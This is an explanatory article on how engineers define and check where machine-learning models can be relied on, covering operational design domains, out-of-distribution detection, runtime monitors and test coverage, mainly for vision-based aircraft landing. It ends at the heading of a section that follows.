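# Predicting where a machine-learning model will fail: stated domains of validity, formal proof and out-of-distribution detection

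## What a model's domain of validity is

A machine-learning model is a function that an algorithm has fitted to examples. Nobody writes down the rule it follows, so engineers cannot look up where that rule stops holding. Instead, they try to define a domain of validity, the conditions under which people may rely on the model's outputs. Outside that domain, the model usually still returns outputs, sometimes with as much stated confidence as within it. In driving, medicine and aviation, a wrong output can do harm before anyone notices it, so many researchers study how far people can predict such failures.

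Researchers have worked out one case, vision-based landing, in some detail. A camera on the aircraft photographs the runway during the approach. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which one network draws a box around the runway, another finds key points such as the runway's four corners, and geometry turns those points into a position for the aircraft. From several kilometres away, the runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) estimates that errors of more than two pixels can put the calculated position off by hundreds of metres.

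*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) shows an image on which a corner-finding network places the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The network also outputs a standard deviation for every coordinate to indicate how far off it may be. A later check found no aircraft position from which the real runway would show those four corners, even within the stated deviations, so the deviations were too small to cover the mistake. This is a confident error, a wrong output to which the model gives a high probability. It matters because other equipment acts on the stated confidence. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) describes feeding the vision estimate into an extended Kalman filter, a program that merges readings from several sensors and weights each by its stated uncertainty. A wrong reading therefore pulls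 the merged position further off when its stated uncertainty is small.

### Three sets under one name

"Domain of validity" can refer to the operational design domain, to the region the training data cover, or to the inputs on which the model is right.

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions, written down by people, under which a model is designed to work. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023), a public collection of runway images, defines its ODD partly by ranges for six numbers that give the aircraft's position and orientation. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and within 4 degrees of the centreline. The runway must have the striped threshold marking known as the piano, and nothing may hide it. The aircraft must also be in the approach cone of only one runway, in clear daylight without bad weather.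 Most of these conditions can be checked with position sensors and a weather report, without running the model.

The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the training examples came, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that comes from a different distribution. Researchers have only a sample of the training distribution, so the boundary between in-distribution and OOD inputs is vague. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a standard set of small photographs in three steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. They see no objective way to say at which step the photographs became OOD, and hold that only the training images themselves are indisputably in distribution. By convention, researchers count held-out test images as in distribution and build the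 OOD set from another collection or from altered images.

Model scope is the set of inputs on which a particular model is acceptably correct. Guérin and colleagues write it as

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) },

where f is the model and Ω stands for an oracle that returns the right answer. Retraining the model changes D_f and leaves the ODD where it was. Working out D_f takes the right answers, which are exactly what an aircraft lacks while it is landing. "Acceptably" also hides a choice. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, accept a box around the runway only if the area it shares with the true box reaches 70% of the area the two cover together, where most applications settle for 50%. A stricter tolerance shrinks the scope of the same network. Valentin and colleagues use "out-of-model-scope" in another sense, for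 an image in which the network has not found enough of the internal features that matter to the task. A program can test for that in flight, but it is evidence about correctness and can be mistaken.

These ideas developed in separate fields. Chemists who predict toxicity from molecular structure adopted the idea early. Under the OECD's 2004 validation principles, every such model should have a defined domain of applicability. The ODD comes from driving automation and standard J3016 of SAE International, an engineering body, according to Dario and colleagues. Statisticians have studied outliers for decades, but OOD detection in deep learning is recent. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) traces it to 2016, when Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using the highest probability a classifier assigns to any class as a sign that the input is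 familiar.

### Where the sets come apart

Dario and colleagues place the training distribution and the model scope inside the ODD, and they acknowledge that this is a choice. But only 7,868 of their own 12,212 training images met the ODD's geometric limits, and they had to discard the rest.

**Outside the ODD.** *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) includes a photograph of a real runway at night, which LARD's daylight condition excludes. A network trained on 1,000 real daytime photographs draws no box on it. That network's average precision, a score out of 100 for how well its boxes match the true ones, is 15.21 on a set of 200 night photographs, against 58.60 by day. Four other networks, whose training included simulated night images, all find the runway in the same photograph and score between 42 and 44 on the night set. The photograph is outside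 the ODD for all five networks, but whether it is within model scope depends on the network. Similarly, a network that Bougacha and colleagues trained only on runways inside their revised ODD still found 4,632 of the 8,178 test runways that lay just beyond the ODD's geometric limits.

**Inside the ODD but OOD.** For *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha and colleagues rendered the same aircraft positions with several programs, including flight simulators and globes made of satellite pictures. Every rendering of a given position on the approach to runway 14R at Toulouse, in clear daylight, can satisfy all the conditions of the ODD. But the Bing Maps rendering is OOD for a network trained only on images from the simulator X-Plane. That network did well on X-Plane images and poorly on images from all the other sources. An out-of-focus lens would likewise make a real camera's images OOD, and no position sensor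 or weather report would detect the problem.

**In distribution but wrong.** The image with the misplaced far end probably belongs in this category. The paper warns of confident mistakes on OOD inputs in particular, but it presents this one as an example of a common failure mode, and its validation images were drawn at random from the same collection as the training images. Errors of this kind are not rare. In the experiment by Dario and colleagues, 12.7% of test images passed checks on both the aircraft's position and the image's appearance, yet the runway network still got them wrong. Classifiers often misclassify even some of their training data, as *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out.

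A model can be right about inputs from outside its training distribution. Chigot and colleagues also trained a network on simulated daytime images alone and tested it on real daytime photographs of airports that were not in its training data. It scored 59.04, compared with 58.60 for the network trained on real photographs, though it was trained on ten times as many images and far more airports. Its starting weights had also been fitted to a general collection of real photographs, so its training distribution is again vague, and one can argue about how far outside it the test photographs were.

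A check for unfamiliar inputs, however good, would reject the correct box on that daytime photograph and let the misplaced far end through.

### Covariate and semantic shift

Most of these cases involve covariate shift, a change in how inputs look that leaves the right answers unchanged. Night, sensor noise and thin fog alter the pixels but don't move the runway's corners. Semantic shift occurs when a model receives inputs whose right answer is not among its possible answers. For example, the corner-finding network computes each corner as a weighted average of positions in the image, so it always returns four points, and any four points are wrong for a picture of a motorway with no runway.

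An alarm for unfamiliar inputs reliably indicates an error only under semantic shift, where an unfamiliar input guarantees a wrong output. Under covariate shift, the model's output may still be correct. The boundary between the two kinds of shift is also blurry. Guérin and colleagues show a photograph of a dog so overexposed that they wonder whether "dog" is still the right label, and dense enough fog raises the same doubt about a runway.

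### Scores, thresholds and two ways to grade them

In this literature, a detector is a function that scores how unfamiliar each input is and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. (Networks that find objects in pictures, including runways, are also called detectors, but they do a different job.) A monitor is any check during operation that can reject an input or an output. Monitors include detectors, a rule on the aircraft's distance from the runway, and the geometric check that exposed the misplaced far end.

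The table lists invented scores for ten familiar and ten unfamiliar inputs, where a higher score means less familiar. It also shows whether the runway model's output was right.

| Familiar input: score | Model's output | Unfamiliar input: score | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | right | 18 | wrong |
| 8 | wrong | 33 | right |
| 12 | right | 47 | right |
| 15 | right | 55 | wrong |
| 20 | right | 58 | right |
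| 24 | right | 66 | right |
| 30 | wrong | 72 | wrong |
| 35 | right | 80 | right |
| 42 | right | 88 | right |
| 61 | right | 95 | wrong |

AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random OOD input as less familiar than a random familiar one. Ten inputs of each kind make 100 pairs. If the detector scores the OOD input as less familiar in 88 of them, the AUROC is 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC is also the area under the curve that plots the detector's hit rate against its false alarm rate at every possible threshold, so it doesn't depend on which threshold is chosen.

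A working system has to use a single threshold. FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs. (It is called a "false positive rate" because "familiar" counts as the positive verdict.) With only ten familiar inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all ten, so the threshold has to be 61. Five of the ten unfamiliar inputs score below 61 and are accepted, so FPR@95 is 50%. A detector with a respectable AUROC can therefore accept half of the inputs it is meant to reject. Most of the errors here are due to one familiar input with an unusually high score. If it had scored 43 instead of 61, FPR@95 would drop to 20%, while the AUROC would rise only to 0.91.

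Both numbers also depend on which unfamiliar inputs the tester collected. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) argues that developers can measure a detector's false-alarm rate and rank detectors against each other. However, they cannot state what share of out-of-scope inputs a detector will catch in use, because nobody has a representative sample of those inputs. That share is sometimes easier to calculate for a simple rule. Suppose a component is meant for German roads, and vehicles abroad make up half of its out-of-scope cases. A location check that catches 99% of those vehicles catches 49.5% of all out-of-scope cases.

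### Unfamiliar, wrong, and how often

People ask three questions about a deployed model that are easy to confuse: whether an input is unfamiliar, whether an output is wrong, and how often the model will be wrong next month.

The two questions have different answers in the table. The detector separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones well, with an AUROC of 0.88, but the same scores barely separate wrong outputs from right ones. The six wrong and fourteen right outputs make 84 pairs, and the wrong output has the higher score in only 44 of them. That gives an AUROC of 0.52, where chance would give 0.50. With the threshold at 61, the detector flags five inputs, catching two errors and rejecting three correct outputs, and it misses the other four errors. The example is contrived to make the gap wide, but the definition of a detector allows such a case.

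The question about next month concerns no single input. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines a model's probability of failure as

Pr(failure) = Σ 1_f(x) · Pr(x),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs, 1_f(x) is 1 if the model is wrong on x and 0 otherwise, and Pr(x) is how often x occurs. A fixed model has no luck of its own: the same image produces the same mistake every time, and all the chance lies in which images turn up. In the table the model errs on 20% of familiar inputs and 40% of unfamiliar ones. If 5% of next month's images are unfamiliar, and those two rates hold, it will be wrong 21% of the time. If a change of season makes half of them unfamiliar, the figure is 30%. Neither the network nor the detector has changed in between.

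Foreseeing a failure means identifying it, or bounding its rate, before deployment. The night photographs did this for the daytime network, and simulation can do it too. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) estimates how often a runway-detection network will fail to detect the runway in simulation. It assumes that glide slopes cluster around 3 degrees and that the need for detection grows as the aircraft gets closer. The estimate's accuracy depends on the simulator and on these assumptions, which the paper suggests replacing with models learned from flight records.

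To catch a failure, a system must reject the output while the aircraft is still on approach, without knowing the right answer. The geometric check does this when the far end of the runway is misplaced. When the researchers deliberately shifted the far end by 184 metres in their validation images, the results were clearly separated from normal ones. Such a check would miss an error that moved all four corners together to match another plausible position of the aircraft, because the corners would still be consistent with each other.

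Finding a failure afterwards requires comparing the model's output with a right answer obtained later. The aircraft's recorded satellite-navigation position and the runway's known coordinates determine where the runway should have appeared in each image, and Chigot and colleagues labelled their real photographs this way. They note that these labels can be wrong when an instrument is out of calibration or when cloud hides the runway at the labelled position.

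## Writing the domain down so that it can be checked

People can write an ODD before any model exists, so work on foreseeing failures usually starts there. To be useful during a landing, the ODD has to consist of conditions that a program can test. For example, "good visibility" has to be replaced with a condition such as "visibility of at least 5 kilometres in the latest airport report", which includes a number the program can check.

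In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) specify the domain of a landing system, following a draft industry standard for machine learning in aviation. People who know the operation list the conditions that matter and set a range, or a list of allowed values, for each. Engineers then work out what each condition means for the model, which here receives only images. The conditions become requirements on the training data and, in operation, rules for a monitor. If no available data can satisfy a condition, the engineers change the list and repeat the process.

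*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sorts the parameters to be listed into three groups. Environmental parameters describe conditions outside the aircraft, such as rain or air temperature. Operational parameters describe what the aircraft is doing, such as its altitude and pitch. System health parameters cover whether the system must keep working with a fault such as a failed sensor.

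### The landing domain

An aircraft on final approach heads for the aiming point, which lies between two rectangular markings 300 metres past the start of the runway. Cappi and colleagues describe the aircraft's position by its distance from that point along the centreline and two angles measured there, and its orientation by three more angles. The ranges for these six numbers define what they call the generic landing approach cone. The table lists these ranges, the conditions they added later, and what a program would need to check each one.

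| Condition | Accepted values | What a check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Distance along the centreline | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles | Satellite navigation, runway coordinates |
| Vertical path angle | −2.2° to −3.8° | The same |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° | The same |
| Yaw, relative to the runway's heading | −10° to 10° | Inertial sensors, runway heading |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | Inertial sensors |
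| Roll | −10° to 10° | Inertial sensors |
| Piano marking | Present | Runway database |
| Runways whose cone contains the aircraft | One | Position, runway database |
| View of the runway | Complete, nothing in the way | The image itself |
| Light | Clear daylight | Clock, position of the sun |
| Weather | No cloud, rain or other adverse weather | Weather report or an extra sensor |

At 3 nautical miles, or 5,556 metres, the limits on the two path angles allow the aircraft to be between 213 and 369 metres above the runway and up to 389 metres to either side of the centreline. The program applies the rule with a few comparisons. Suppose an aircraft is 2 nautical miles out, 180 metres up and 200 metres left of the centreline. Its vertical path angle is 2.8° and its lateral path angle is 3.1°, so it is inside the cone. If it drifts another 100 metres to the left, the lateral angle becomes 4.6°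 and the program reports that the aircraft has left the domain.

Writing the conditions down also lets a reader check them against each other. The distance range runs to within 148 metres of the aiming point, but the runway starts 300 metres before that point. On these definitions, an aircraft at the near end of the range has already passed the start of the runway, so a forward-facing camera can't see the runway's near corners. The visibility condition therefore excludes positions that the distance range allows.

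Cappi and colleagues started with the cone and added other conditions for reasons that have little to do with how airlines land. An object detector cannot determine which of two parallel runways the aircraft should use, so they restricted the domain to positions in the cone of a single runway. They limited it to clear daylight because Google Earth Studio, which produced most of their images, could not render bad weather or realistic night scenes. That limit became obsolete when they later added Microsoft Flight Simulator as a source of images. Restrictions like these must be reported to the people who design the whole aircraft system, because someone must decide what the aircraft does at night.

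Engineers then have to translate the conditions into properties of images, and geometry works well for position. In a camera with a focal length of f pixels, an object W metres wide and Z metres away appears about fW/Z pixels wide. With f = 1,000, the near end of a 45-metre-wide runway is 8.6 pixels wide when the aircraft is 3 nautical miles from the aiming point. Engineers can project all four corners of the runway in the same way to find where in the image it can appear and how large it can be.

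Weather is harder to translate into measurable image properties. Cappi and colleagues suggest ranges for contrast and brightness, and ask for a justification that those ranges represent the weather in question. The justification can be weak, because a dark image may show dusk or a runway surrounded by forest.

They also sort the visible features of an image by how much each should matter to the task. The runway's four-sided outline and its main markings are primary concepts, which means that an object missing any of them is not a runway. Tyre marks are secondary, because they help but many runways have few of them. The colour of the surrounding fields should make no difference, and a model that relies on it has a bias that should be removed. Cars and a central divider are evidence against a runway, since they belong to a motorway. From a few kilometres away, however, the markings and the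 cars may be too small to see, and a motorway then has much the same outline as a runway. The concepts are therefore useful for inspecting a model after training, but a program could not apply them as a rule to every image.

### What the rules catch

Even conditions that are easy to check can go unchecked. Cappi and colleagues plotted the aircraft positions in the LARD training set and found that they span the whole cone. But when Dario and colleagues tested those images against the six ranges, only 7,868 of 12,212 (64%) were inside. Both findings can be true, because the positions can fill the cone and also extend beyond it. The test was also lenient, because it covered only position and orientation. It could not have covered weather, which the dataset does not record.

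A network trained on the full set would have learned partly from approaches that the ODD excludes. This does not necessarily harm the network, and some engineers deliberately train on a wider range than they intend to use. But a network trained on all of LARD is different from one trained only on the landing domain, and an accuracy figure for one may not hold for the other.

In operation, the same comparisons serve as a monitor. Dario and colleagues assume that sensors supply the aircraft's position and orientation with each image, and their monitor rejects the image if any of these six numbers is out of range. The rules are simple enough for engineers to verify and certify, but the monitor can only check what the sensors measure. When the researchers added artificial fog to test images, the recorded positions stayed the same, so the monitor could not detect the fog, although their ODD explicitly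 excludes it. On unaltered test images, the monitor caught under a quarter of the network's errors.

An extra sensor would solve the problem of fog, but the condition that nothing may hide the runway is harder to check. A program can use geometry to work out whether the runway should be in the frame. To find out whether a cloud or another aircraft is in front of it, though, the program has to recognise the runway in the image, which is the task the monitor is supposed to check.

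Rules can test only the conditions that someone has listed. Kaakai and colleagues use "novelty" for data that satisfy every stated parameter but would fall outside the ODD if it included one more parameter. The landing domain has no system health parameters, so a smeared lens or a slightly loosened camera mount passes every check in the table.

Their worked example, an aircraft's flight envelope, shows how another kind of gap arises when engineers derive a model's domain from the aircraft's. The envelope states the combinations of altitude and speed at which the aircraft must function. A take-off component covers only part of it, with speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. The model inside the component covers even less, starting at sea level, because there is too little take-off data from lower airfields. At an airfield below sea level,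 the component is inside its domain but the model is outside its own, so another part of the component has to take over. The Mach 0.4 limit may also be too low. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed it during take-off, and if the designers meant to include them, the first evidence of the mistake may come from a flight.

### Applicability domains in chemistry

Chemists have dealt with a simpler version of this problem for longer. They fit models that predict a property such as toxicity from descriptors, which are numbers that summarise a molecule's structure. To satisfy the OECD principle from the previous section, they usually compute a domain of applicability from the descriptors of the training molecules instead of writing it down in advance.

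The simplest version is a bounding box, which accepts a new molecule if each descriptor lies between the smallest and largest training values. A distance method accepts it if it is close enough to the training molecules, or to their average. The third common method uses leverage,

h = x′(X′X)⁻¹x,

where X is the table of training descriptors, with one row per molecule and a column of ones for the model's constant term, and x is the new molecule's row in the same format. With n training molecules and p descriptors, the average leverage of the training set is (p + 1)/n. The usual warning level is three times that, 3(p + 1)/n.

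An invented example has twelve molecules with two descriptors each: (1, 3), (3, 1), (3, 5), (5, 3), (5, 7), (7, 5), (7, 9), (9, 7), (9, 11), (11, 9), (11, 13) and (13, 11). The descriptors rise together, so the molecules form a diagonal band. Both descriptors range from 1 to 13. The warning level is 3 × 3/12 = 0.75.

| New molecule | In the bounding box? | Distance to nearest training molecule | Leverage | Leverage verdict |
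|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 2) | Yes | 5.8 | 2.17 | Outside |
| (14, 14) | No | 3.2 | 0.43 | Inside |
| (7, 7) | Yes | 2.0 | 0.08 | Inside |

The box accepts (12, 2), a combination unlike anything in the training set, because it checks each descriptor separately. It also rejects (14, 14), which extends the band only slightly. Leverage gives the opposite result for both points because X′X includes how the descriptors vary together. The landing cone is also a box with six independent ranges, so it would accept a steep bank close to the ground as long as each number was within its own limits.

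For a linear model fitted by least squares, the variance of the fitted value at x is the error variance times the leverage h, provided that the linear form is right and the measurement errors are independent with equal variance. At a molecule with high leverage, different measurement errors could easily have moved the fitted line. The formula isn't guaranteed to hold for a neural network, and even for a linear model it assumes that the same line still holds at (14, 14), which is open to doubt. Leverage is also lowest at the average of the training data, whether or not there are any training molecules nearby. If the training set consisted of two separate clusters, leverage would be lowest in the empty space between them.

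### Deriving the domain from data

Methods that follow the data more closely can avoid that last problem. Christensen, Köster and colleagues build an ODD from recorded operating conditions in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026). They distinguish parameter ranges from the relations between parameters, such as how an aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather. Experts can often state the ranges, but many of the relations are almost impossible to write down in advance. Drawing the tightest convex shape around the recorded points doesn't solve this, because if the points form a crescent, the shape also includes the empty space inside the curve.

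Their method places a smooth bump, a kernel, on each recorded point xᵢ. The height of that bump at a new point x is

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)′ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ)),

where Σᵢ sets how far the bump reaches in each direction. The combined affinity is α(x) = 1 − Π(1 − αᵢ(x)), which is close to 1 if x is near at least one recorded point and close to 0 if it is far from all of them. A point belongs to the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold. If the developers have examples of conditions that are definitely outside, the program shrinks the bumps that contribute most there until the affinity of every such example is low enough.

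If the twelve molecules are the recorded points and every bump has a width of 2, the affinity is 0.98 at (7, 7), about 0.5 at (14, 14) and 0.03 at (12, 2). Whether (14, 14) is inside the domain now depends on the threshold. Christensen and colleagues set the threshold using recorded points that they held back, so that the ODD wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of normal operation, assuming that future operation resembles those points. As with detectors, this does not limit the share of unsuitable conditions that the ODD wrongly includes.

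The result is the same whatever order the data arrive in, which makes it easier to defend to a certification authority than a trained network. Christensen and colleagues leave neural detectors out of their method because such a detector would need its own ODD. The kernels can only represent conditions that somebody recorded as numbers, so they can't account for how clean the lens was if nobody measured it. The method also learns where the system has operated, which may include conditions where it operated often but performed badly.

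In *Learning Monitorable Operational Design Domains for Assured Autonomy*, Torfah, Xie and colleagues (2022) instead define the ODD by outcomes, as the set of conditions under which using a component does not endanger the system. This is close to what the previous section called model scope. They run the system in simulation and train a monitor to predict, from a sequence of observations, whether the system is about to leave that set. They then search for cases the monitor gets wrong and retrain it with those cases included. Such a monitor can detect dangerous combinations of conditions that no expert listed, at least where the simulator reproduces them. But people can't read it as a list of conditions and object to an entry, and it can be wrong in situations the simulator never produced.

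In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (2025), Torens, Jünger and colleagues at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, propose a monitor that keeps the written rules and adds limits learned from data. It checks the state of the aircraft and its surroundings, as well as image properties such as brightness and saturation. The rules cover conditions that the sensors measure, while the image limits give the monitor some chance of detecting a change, such as fog, that does not affect the aircraft's position or orientation.

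### When the task resists specification

There is reason to doubt that a domain can be written down in much detail, because developers use machine learning for tasks they cannot specify. If somebody could write down which arrangements of pixels are runways, an ordinary program could identify them. Dario and colleagues raise this difficulty themselves, noting that it seems odd to demand a full specification of the domain when models learn from examples in cases where a full specification is out of reach.

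They reply that conditions can be specified even where the task cannot. Nobody can define a runway in pixels, but "no more than 3 nautical miles from the aiming point" clearly describes the aircraft's position, and satellite navigation can confirm it without using the image.

That seems right for every condition with its own sensor, and it is enough to make an ODD worth writing. It is less convincing for the model's actual input. Cappi and colleagues first try to define the domain at the level of images, but this gives an infinite set, every view a camera might record during a landing at any of a vast number of runways, and they call the definition unexploitable. Their ranges for contrast, size and position narrow the set, but two images can agree on every listed property and still differ in the one respect that makes the network fail. The difficulty of specifying the task thus becomes a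 difficulty of specifying the inputs. Engineers can reduce it by adding sensors and parameters, but they cannot know when the list is complete.

The automotive standard ISO 34503 reflects a version of this limit. As Cappi and colleagues explain, it distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, the real conditions a vehicle may meet, which nobody can fully specify. Designers try to bring the ODD as close to the real conditions as they can, and they are responsible for making sure the system switches off outside the ODD.

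### What European rules ask for

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to supply instructions for use. These must state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and robustness, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect either. They must also describe foreseeable circumstances in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights and, where appropriate, give specifications for the input data. The article doesn't use the term ODD. A sentence such as "accuracy may fall in poor light" seems to fit its wording, although no program could test it.

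These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety legislation.

Article 13 does not apply directly to a landing system, because the Act leaves aircraft to aviation law. Aviation rules must instead take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those in Article 13, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is responsible for that work. In EASA's guidance, the operational domain covers the conditions for the whole AI-based system, while the ODD covers those for the AI/ML constituent, which contains one or more models and the software that prepares their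 inputs and processes their outputs. For the landing system, a limit on crosswind would belong to the operational domain, and a limit on image contrast to the ODD.

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, read the guidance as requiring developers to demonstrate complete coverage of the ODD. But Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that it gives only limited help with defining the two domains and tracing one to the other, and uses safety-by-design methods, which build safety in during development, to fill the gap.

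EASA published its first proposal for formal rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and a head of training quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists the operational domain among its main subjects. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) says the aim of AI assurance is to provide evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its "declared operational domain". EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants where the boundaries of that domain lie and what the system should not be used for.

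AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) described the proposal as the first of two, with the second planned for 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation. EASA's September paper does not list the second proposal among the agency's recent publications, but it does list a draft third issue of EASA's guidance, published in June 2026. The draft also covers reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations in which no human may be present. Until binding rules exist, developers can use the second issue, from 2024, to prepare an application for approval, though EASA describes the guidance's objectives as neither definitive nor detailed.

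## Testing whether the data cover the stated domain

Once engineers have written an ODD as a list of ranges, a program can count how much of it a dataset contains. The engineers split each range into bins, assign every image to one bin per parameter, and look for bins, or combinations of bins, without any images. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines the t-way coverage of a dataset D as

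CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|,

where |Uᵗ| is the number of valid combinations of t values from different parameters, and |Dᵗ| is the number of those that occur in D.

Splitting the landing domain's six position and orientation numbers into ten bins each gives these counts:

| Combinations counted | Possible | In one image | Most that 12,212 images can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single bins | 60 | 6 | 100% |
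| Pairs | 1,500 | 15 | 100% |
| Triples | 20,000 | 20 | 100% |
| All six together | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1.2% |

Two of the six parameters can be chosen in 15 ways, each with 100 pairs of bins, for a total of 1,500 pairs. If all 12,212 images in the LARD training set were inside the landing domain, they would contain each pair 122 times on average. Only 7,868 of them (64%) are inside, and these can cover at most 0.8% of the combinations of all six parameters. The same dataset could therefore have complete coverage or less than 1% coverage, depending on t, the number of parameters combined.

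The result also depends on where the bins begin and end. Ten equal bins for distance are each 541 metres long. In the farthest bin, the near end of the runway grows only from 8.6 to 9.5 pixels wide, given the camera and runway from the previous section's example. The nearest bin runs from 689 to 148 metres before the aiming point, so it includes images taken 389 metres before the start of the runway and others taken after the aircraft has passed it. A single image of either kind is enough to mark the bin as covered.

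The number of tests needed for pairwise coverage depends on what testers count as one parameter. *M³-Test* (2026) deals with models that answer questions about pictures, and its tests alter both the picture and the question. If the altered picture is one parameter and the altered question another, pairwise coverage requires testing every altered picture with every altered question. If testers instead split each parameter into the kind of alteration and its strength, a much smaller set of tests can achieve complete pairwise coverage.

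Some measures require more than one example per combination. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, let engineers set a minimum number of images for each combination. *Systematic Training and Testing* also describes a measure that compares two datasets, such as the share of pairs in recorded flights that never occurred in training. Rabe (2026), in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, proposes checking whether every scenario in the ODD has data, whether it has enough, and whether the data represent the ODD without bias. The paper is a research plan and has no results yet.

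### What pairwise coverage assumes

Software testers count pairs of parameter values because they can't run every combination. A covering array is a small set of tests that includes every combination of values for any t parameters at least once, where t is 2 for pairs. For the six landing parameters, about 120 well-chosen images could cover all 1,500 pairs.

This saves work without losing much if failures depend on only a few parameters at a time. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) state that if combinations of n or fewer parameters can trigger every fault, testing all combinations of n parameters is effectively as good as testing everything. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reports in *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* that, in its studies of ordinary software, one or two parameters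 caused most failures, and all or nearly all failures involved no more than six.

NIST warns that covering pairs of parameters is not enough and recommends covering combinations of four to six. In the landing example, four-way coverage takes at least 10,000 images, and six-way coverage takes the full million. Suppose the network fails only when the aircraft is far away, well to the left of the centreline and banked to the right. Those three parameters have 1,000 combinations of bins, so a pairwise set of 120 images leaves out at least 88% of them, quite possibly including the one where the network fails.

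Pairwise testing also assumes that one test is enough for each combination. NIST gives the example of a fault that appears when altitude is 0 and volume is below 2.2, so any test that meets both conditions will reveal it. A neural network has no such condition in its code, so it may find the runway in one image and miss it in another from the same bins.

The evidence for low-order failures comes from conventional programs, and *TestifAI* (2026) describes this pattern as an assumption when testers apply the method to deep learning. Other researchers have counted the internal units of a network that a test set activates, but *M³-Test* cites a finding that this kind of coverage can rise without the tests finding more defects. The paper therefore judges test suites by the failures they expose.

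### How many tests an error rate needs

Coverage records which conditions the developers tried. To find out how often the model fails, they need a number of tests that depends on the error rate they want to demonstrate. Suppose the model fails on a share p of inputs, and testers draw n inputs independently. The chance that they see no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

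because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Turned around, n tests without a failure give a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were above that bound, a run without failures would have had less than a 5% chance.

To support a claim of at most 1 error in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 inputs without an error. For 1 in a million, they need about 3 million. A test set the size of LARD's training set could support a claim of about 1 in 4,000 at best. A single error in n inputs raises the upper bound on the error rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so testers would need over 50% more inputs to support the same claim.

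The inputs also have to be independent. Successive images from one approach are not, because if the sun dazzles the camera in one image, it probably does so in the next. Pai gives the example of a component that looks for no-entry signs while an aircraft is taxiing. Its target is at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight, even though the system's failure would count only as minor. By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate requires 15,000 flights without a failure, and each flight counts once, however many images the camera takes.

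Kalra and Paddock (2016) made the same calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died in crashes for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous vehicles do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 vehicles, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years.

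That is the most favourable case, since it assumes no deaths. If the vehicles were exactly as dangerous as human drivers and the developer wanted to measure their death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died, which would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would support a claim about the injury rate.

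In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a message to a system-safety mailing list, a researcher objects that Kalra and Paddock consider only a car's mileage. Nobody would build an autonomous vehicle without extensive precautions, and these give some confidence in its safety before the first mile. The researcher and colleagues therefore calculate how much driving adds to that confidence. But strong claims are still hard to prove with their method, and the result depends heavily on the developer's initial confidence.

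### Why the sample has to match deployment

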